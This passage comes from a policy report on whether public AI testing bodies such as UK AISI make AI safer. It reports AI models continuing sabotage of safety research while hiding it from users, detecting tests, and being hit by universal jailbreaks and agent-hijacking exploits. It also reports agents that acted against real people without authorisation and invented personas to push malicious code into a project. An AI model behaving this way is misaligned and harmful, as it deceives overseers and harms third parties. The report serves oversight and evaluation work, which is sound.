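A body without a statute can change as quickly as AI does. AISI began with general questions about foundation models and later added teams on criminal misuse and on investigating AI agents, without waiting for Parliament. A statute can make such changes harder. OTA's law forbids the office to operate laboratories or test facilities, which was a reasonable way to save money in 1972. If Congress revived OTA, the office might need an amendment before it could run a frontier model on its own computers.

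Informal bodies can be influential too. Transformer judged in July 2026 that AISI appeared to have more influence across its government than the US centre had, although neither had regulatory powers. It cited AISI's contributions to regulation, its work with the National Cyber Security Centre and its staff's close links to the prime minister. Those links are valuable because ministers listen to people they know, but they are fragile because they depend on individuals. Jade Leung, the best-placed of those individuals, gave up her full-time posts two months later.

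Another argument is that legal duties take up staff time. A team of 30 that must produce four reports a year, answer formal requests and defend its decisions in court has less time to examine a dangerous model that appears without warning. Developers may also tell a friendly adviser things they would withhold from a regulator.

These are good reasons to keep the law short, but a law is still worth having. In 2026 the administration could easily stop the US centre's reports because the arrangements were informal. A legislature could require publication with an exception for dangerous details, name the official the body reports to, and make ministers give written reasons for dismissing its director. The director could decide everything else, including which risks to study, how to test for them and which teams to hire.

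The arrangements should also address the complaint of OTA's critics that it was slow, since a body that lasts may stay slow. A review every five years, like the one for the FDA's fees, would force the legislature to decide whether the work was still worth the money. The FDA's experience suggests that this review should be separate from the levy, so that developers cannot use each renewal to bargain over how the body tests their models.

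## What evidence shows that this spending makes AI safer?

Government testers have found weaknesses in the safeguards of AI models, and developers have repaired them. This is the best evidence that public spending on AI expertise makes AI safer. Most of this evidence comes from the developers' own accounts, and no published study has measured whether the repairs prevented any harm.

### From money to less harm

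Public money makes AI safer through several steps. A government pays for staff, computing power and grants, which produce tests and research. Someone then has to act differently because of a finding. An engineer might repair a safeguard, or a company might postpone a launch. Finally, that decision has to prevent harm.

| Step | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Money to staff and equipment | Budgets and staff numbers | Little, though many governments publish few details |
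| Staff to tests and research | Published evaluations, papers and free software | Whether somebody else would have done the same work |
| Findings to decisions | Repairs that developers credit to public testers | A known case in which AISI's findings delayed a launch |
| Decisions to less harm | Almost none | Any estimate of attacks or accidents avoided |

The last step is the hardest to observe. If a repaired safeguard stops a criminal from using a model to attack a hospital, the hospital never learns that it was a target.

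### What AISI's tests have measured

AISI built a simulated attack on a company's network, called The Last Ones. A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. According to The Decoder, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens in the spring 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

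| Model | Complete takeovers in ten attempts | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 | — |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | — |

The AI Security Institute reported three takeovers by GPT-5.5, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the newer model, gives two. The difference matters because ten attempts is a small sample. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good, a gap as large as two against seven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and one as large as three against seven about 18%. The rise across all the models is more convincing than any single comparison.

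AISI concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack at least a small company network with weak security, if it already had access and was told to attack. AISI tested the model on a simulated network that had no defenders and was much simpler than a real one. In a second simulation of similar overall difficulty, with antivirus software on every machine, the model reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts but never finished.

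These results show how fast the danger is growing, but they don't reduce it. Officials could use them to warn companies or decide which defences to pay for. AISI has published joint work with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced AI, but nobody has shown that this made organisations harder to attack.

Some of this information would exist without AISI. Irregular, a private security company, also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it had trouble with well-defended targets. AISI's main contribution is to run the same simulation on rival companies' models, so a minister can compare them without relying on tests the companies chose.

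Another AISI evaluation examined whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research. The testers gave the model research tasks, looked for signs that it was deliberately doing them badly, and found no confirmed cases. They then placed it in the middle of tasks where sabotage had already begun. It continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, the same rate as GPT-5.5. In 76% of those cases, the model mentioned the sabotage in its private reasoning but not in its messages to the user.

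That is moderately reassuring. But the model sometimes wrote that it was being tested, in 3.2% of runs in the first part and 9% in the second, and it may have detected this more often without writing it down. AISI also tested only a limited range of situations. It found that monitoring software caught bad behaviour much more reliably when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. A developer could use this finding to design a monitoring system, but OpenAI does not say that it changed one because of AISI's result.

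### Weaknesses that developers repaired

The evidence is stronger for safeguards. From May to August 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around the safeguards that work for many different forbidden requests. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to different reports by changing the product, changing how it enforced its rules, or retraining the software that monitors for misuse.

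The US centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in the same period. Its staff first thought attackers could not use the flaws, but then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

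Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several weaknesses that the two bodies found and the company repaired. One discovery led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards instead of blocking a single method of attack. Such a redesign could protect against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so it is probably more useful than many small repairs.

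The companies published these accounts voluntarily and on the same day, and they had an interest in appearing cooperative. NIST cites the accounts as evidence of its centre's success, so its statement doesn't independently confirm them. But a company gains little by admitting that outsiders broke its safeguards, and both accounts are specific about what was wrong.

AISI's testing helped make GPT-5.6 harder to misuse but did not make it secure. In every round of testing, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific methods AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

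Safeguards seem to be improving. The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the newer one's safeguards for certain kinds of request. It still found weaknesses in every system it had tested. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AISI's work, because developers were also spending more on safeguards.

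### What would have happened without the testers?

Public bodies did only some of the testing. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing in 2025. For GPT-5.6, four private teams tested the safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. The best attack from that search succeeded in 10% of tests at first and in none after further repairs.

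Some of AISI's findings may also matter less than they appear to. Its testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring software and worked with the company's account-banning system switched off. Real attackers have neither advantage, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder for them to find.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these unknowns. Suppose a public team costs £6 million and reports 12 weaknesses a year, six of which nobody else would have found in time. If one in ten of those six would have led to a serious attack, the team prevents 0.6 attacks a year on average. It pays for itself if an attack would cost more than £10 million.

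If instead only one of the 12 would have gone unnoticed and the chance of an attack was one in 100, the team prevents 0.01 attacks a year, and an attack would have to cost more than £600 million for the team to be worth the money. Both sets of assumptions are consistent with everything the developers have published. The team may still be worth the money in the second case, because governments worry about biological attacks that would cost far more than that, but the number of repairs alone is not enough to show that.

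### Has a finding delayed or changed a release?

AISI's findings have changed products before launch. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 between rounds of AISI's testing. But no AISI finding is known to have made a developer postpone a launch.

The closest American case is the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, though the US centre's tests seem to have had very little influence on them. According to the news site Forkast, the government disabled the model in June 2026 because of weaknesses in its safeguards, and lifted the controls on 1 July after negotiations. A government can therefore take a model off the market over a safety problem. Forkast also reports that AISI found signs of potentially worse weaknesses in GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released widely that month.

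OpenAI made the more important decision about GPT-6 Astra on the basis of its own tests. It concluded that the model had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company then encrypted versions of the model, monitored its use of tools and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules.

AISI still gave the public information it would otherwise have lacked. In the safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, 25 days after the overview came out, the AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks put malicious code into software that other people will install. Both results could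 be correct, since a model can behave better in ordinary work and worse in one kind of hacking test. But someone who read only OpenAI's overview would have had too favourable an impression of the model.

Critics object that such institutes publish tests that nobody has to act on. Developers readily fix flaws, because fixes are cheap and a public failure would embarrass them. But the evidence supports the critics when acting is expensive, as with delaying a release, which can lose a company customers and let a rival get ahead. There is no known case of voluntary testing leading to such a delay.

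The objection also applies to access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that AISI did not take part in testing Mythos 5.1, so it missed the period when Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch. AISI could find a weakness after launch, but customers would already be using the model.

### When the testing itself goes wrong

Government testing can also create danger. In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber evaluation with open internet access and some safety filters switched off to see the models' full abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the AI agents then took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

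The testers examined 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, made between 25 and 28 July, and found 19 unauthorised actions, according to the technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

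Any estimate of AISI's benefit has to subtract this kind of risk. The setup was unusually permissive, and if the test had planted the code, it could have harmed people who had nothing to do with AI. A government that funds dangerous tests therefore also has to fund secure places to run them.

The incident also led Anthropic to pause some outside cyber evaluations and tighten its containment and monitoring, Ticong reports. AISI announced changes to its own security on 1 October. In Anthropic's later simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that these figures do not predict real-world behaviour. The company also had other recent security incidents to respond to, so AISI can't take credit for the whole improvement.

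### Counting outputs, and what auditors have checked

AISI's blog had about 40 new posts between January and late October 2026, including model evaluations, new software and announcements of partnerships. Its study of how AI models persuade people appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025.

The AI Security Institute's most widely shared work may be Inspect, the free software that it and others use to run evaluations. The institute says that governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and its related tools. It doesn't say how many users there are, and even a large number wouldn't show whether they ran better tests than they would have with other software. It would be useful to know how many dangerous behaviours testers found with Inspect and then reported to a developer.

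Large counts of tests and harmful behaviours can be misleading as evidence of safety. Raconteur reported that AISI had evaluated 22 models, made 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, but had published only two detailed evaluations by then. If AISI had made twice as many attempts of the same kind, it would probably have counted about twice as many harmful behaviours without making anyone safer. Judging managers by that count would also give them good reason to repeat easy attacks on weak models.

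Official auditors in Britain have not supplied this evidence. In late November 2026, the latest work listed on the National Audit Office's *Science and innovation* page included reports on UKRI's grants and on research infrastructure, but none on whether AISI was good value for money. The auditors had examined DSIT's accounts for 2025/26, when AISI was still part of the department, but an audit of accounts checks whether spending was recorded properly and does not measure whether safeguards became stronger.

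The National Audit Office has examined the use of AI in government and found that 70% of the bodies it surveyed were piloting or planning to use it. Information Security Buzz reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also looked at the government's use of AI. Both inquiries were about using AI to improve public services rather than spending on AI expertise or safety research.

DSIT's usual measures would not help much either. In her letter to a parliamentary committee, Kendall listed patents, publications, citations, private investment, productivity and jobs, and cited an estimate that each £1 of civil public research brings £8 in net economic benefits in the long run. These measures would count a much-cited paper on AI deception as a success even if no developer used it, but would miss a weakness that AISI reported privately and OpenAI fixed the next day.

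### What economists have found in other fields

Economists have better evidence on whether public research money produces results that would not otherwise exist. This is hard to measure because governments tend to fund promising subjects, which might have advanced anyway. Four American-led studies address different parts of the question.

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Expert panels rank applications within a scientific field, while separate institutes fund them by disease, so some combinations of field and disease receive more money for reasons unrelated to how promising they are. The economists compared these combinations and traced the research to later patents by drug and biotechnology companies. An extra $10 million in funding led to 2.7 more patents.

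This is good evidence that public grants can produce knowledge that companies use, but the number itself does not apply to AI safety. A drug company patents a discovery because it can sell the drug, while much of the best safety research produces a published method or a repaired safeguard, with nothing to patent. Publicly funded health research also supplies an industry that already wants the results, whereas an AI developer may have little commercial use for a better test of whether its model deceives people.

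Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used data on industries in wealthy countries and on French companies to test whether public money replaces private research spending. To isolate the effect of public funding, they relied on changes in defence research budgets, which governments usually make for military reasons. A 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by 5% to 6%.

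That result weakens the worry that companies pocket public support, but it describes total research spending in an industry. If AI developers responded similarly to public grants, they might spend the extra money on more capable models, which would make the problem harder. The finding is most relevant to tools that developers also want, such as software that proves code has no security flaws.

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers measured how much it costs to change what scientists work on. He compared particular topics on which the National Institutes of Health had invited applications with what each scientist had studied before. Scientists needed substantial extra funding to work on a topic even slightly different from their existing work. The invitations also attracted more productive scientists, whose results may have more than made up for the additional cost.

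A funder of AI safety should therefore expect to pay more for a cryptographer's or economist's first project in the field than for another project by someone already in it. The extra expense may be worthwhile, since the field is small and needs people with other skills. Changing research direction could cost less in AI than in medicine, because a computer scientist can start a new experiment without building a laboratory, but nobody has measured the cost in AI.

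Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes to salaries. When a government spends more and the number of scientists cannot grow quickly, part of the money raises the pay of people who would have done research anyway. Goolsbee compared American wage data with federal research spending and concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30% to 50% too high.

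If the same applied to the Alignment Project, its £27 million would buy only as much additional research as £18 million to £21 million would at unchanged salaries. The problem could be worse in AI safety, where few people have the skills and developers compete for them. However, public bodies that pay less than developers are unlikely to be driving up salaries. Moretti and colleagues also found that private research employment grew in the industries they studied, so not all the extra money there went to higher pay.

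The four studies give reason to expect that public grants will produce additional research, but at a higher cost than budget figures indicate. They cannot show that this research will make AI safer. They also provide little evidence about testing bodies such as AISI, whose staff spend much of their time examining particular products.

### How a government could find out

A funder could test the effect of its grants by choosing some of the recipients at random. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 applications in its first round and funded 60. In a similar round, reviewers could fund the 25 best outright and reject the six weakest. The funder would then draw lots to award the remaining 35 grants among the other 70 applications, which would be of roughly equal merit.

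The 35 winners and 35 losers would differ only by chance, so later differences between the groups would mostly reflect the grant. Before the draw, the funder would publish what it planned to measure after three years:

- whether the applicants did the project anyway, with other money;
- whether an independent team could reproduce the result;
- whether a developer or a testing body had used it.

The first measure would finally answer the question of additionality. For the other two, the assessors should not know who won a grant.

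Seventy applications would be enough to detect only a large effect. If somebody used the results of 50% of the winners and 20% of the losers, the funder would need about 39 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 30% and 20%, it would need nearly 300 in each group. Funding 300 projects at £450,000 each would cost £135 million, so several governments would have to run the same experiment and combine their results.

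Averages also hide the rare successes that Chaytor and Gottlieb stress, and a draw of 70 may contain none of them. Funders should therefore keep following the projects after the three years end. They should also limit the lottery to applications that reviewers can't rank against each other, because drawing lots for the best ones would waste the reviewers' knowledge.

Britain has most of what it needs to begin. It already has a Metascience Unit, which studies how to fund research well, and UKRI uses a partial lottery for some small awards of computing time. Whenever UKRI draws lots, it could ask both the winners and the losers a year later what they had done. That would cost very little, but few of the projects would concern AI safety.

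Evaluating government testing bodies requires a different experiment, because a government can't sensibly leave half of all dangerous models untested for comparison. A developer could give AISI and a private team the same version of a model, the same access and the same deadline, and keep them from sharing findings until both had finished.

Suppose AISI found 12 weaknesses, the private team found 15, and six appeared on both lists. Together the two teams would have found 21, and the developer would have missed six of those without AISI. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many both teams missed. The private team found half of AISI's 12 weaknesses. If its 15 were also half of all the weaknesses in the model, there would be about 30, with nine still undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, because a weakness that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the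 other.

The developer would then have to judge how much harm each weakness could do, and an outside expert should check those judgements. Some of this work may already be possible for GPT-5.6, since AISI and four private teams all reported to OpenAI on its safeguards. OpenAI could compare their reports and publish how many weaknesses only AISI had found, without describing them.
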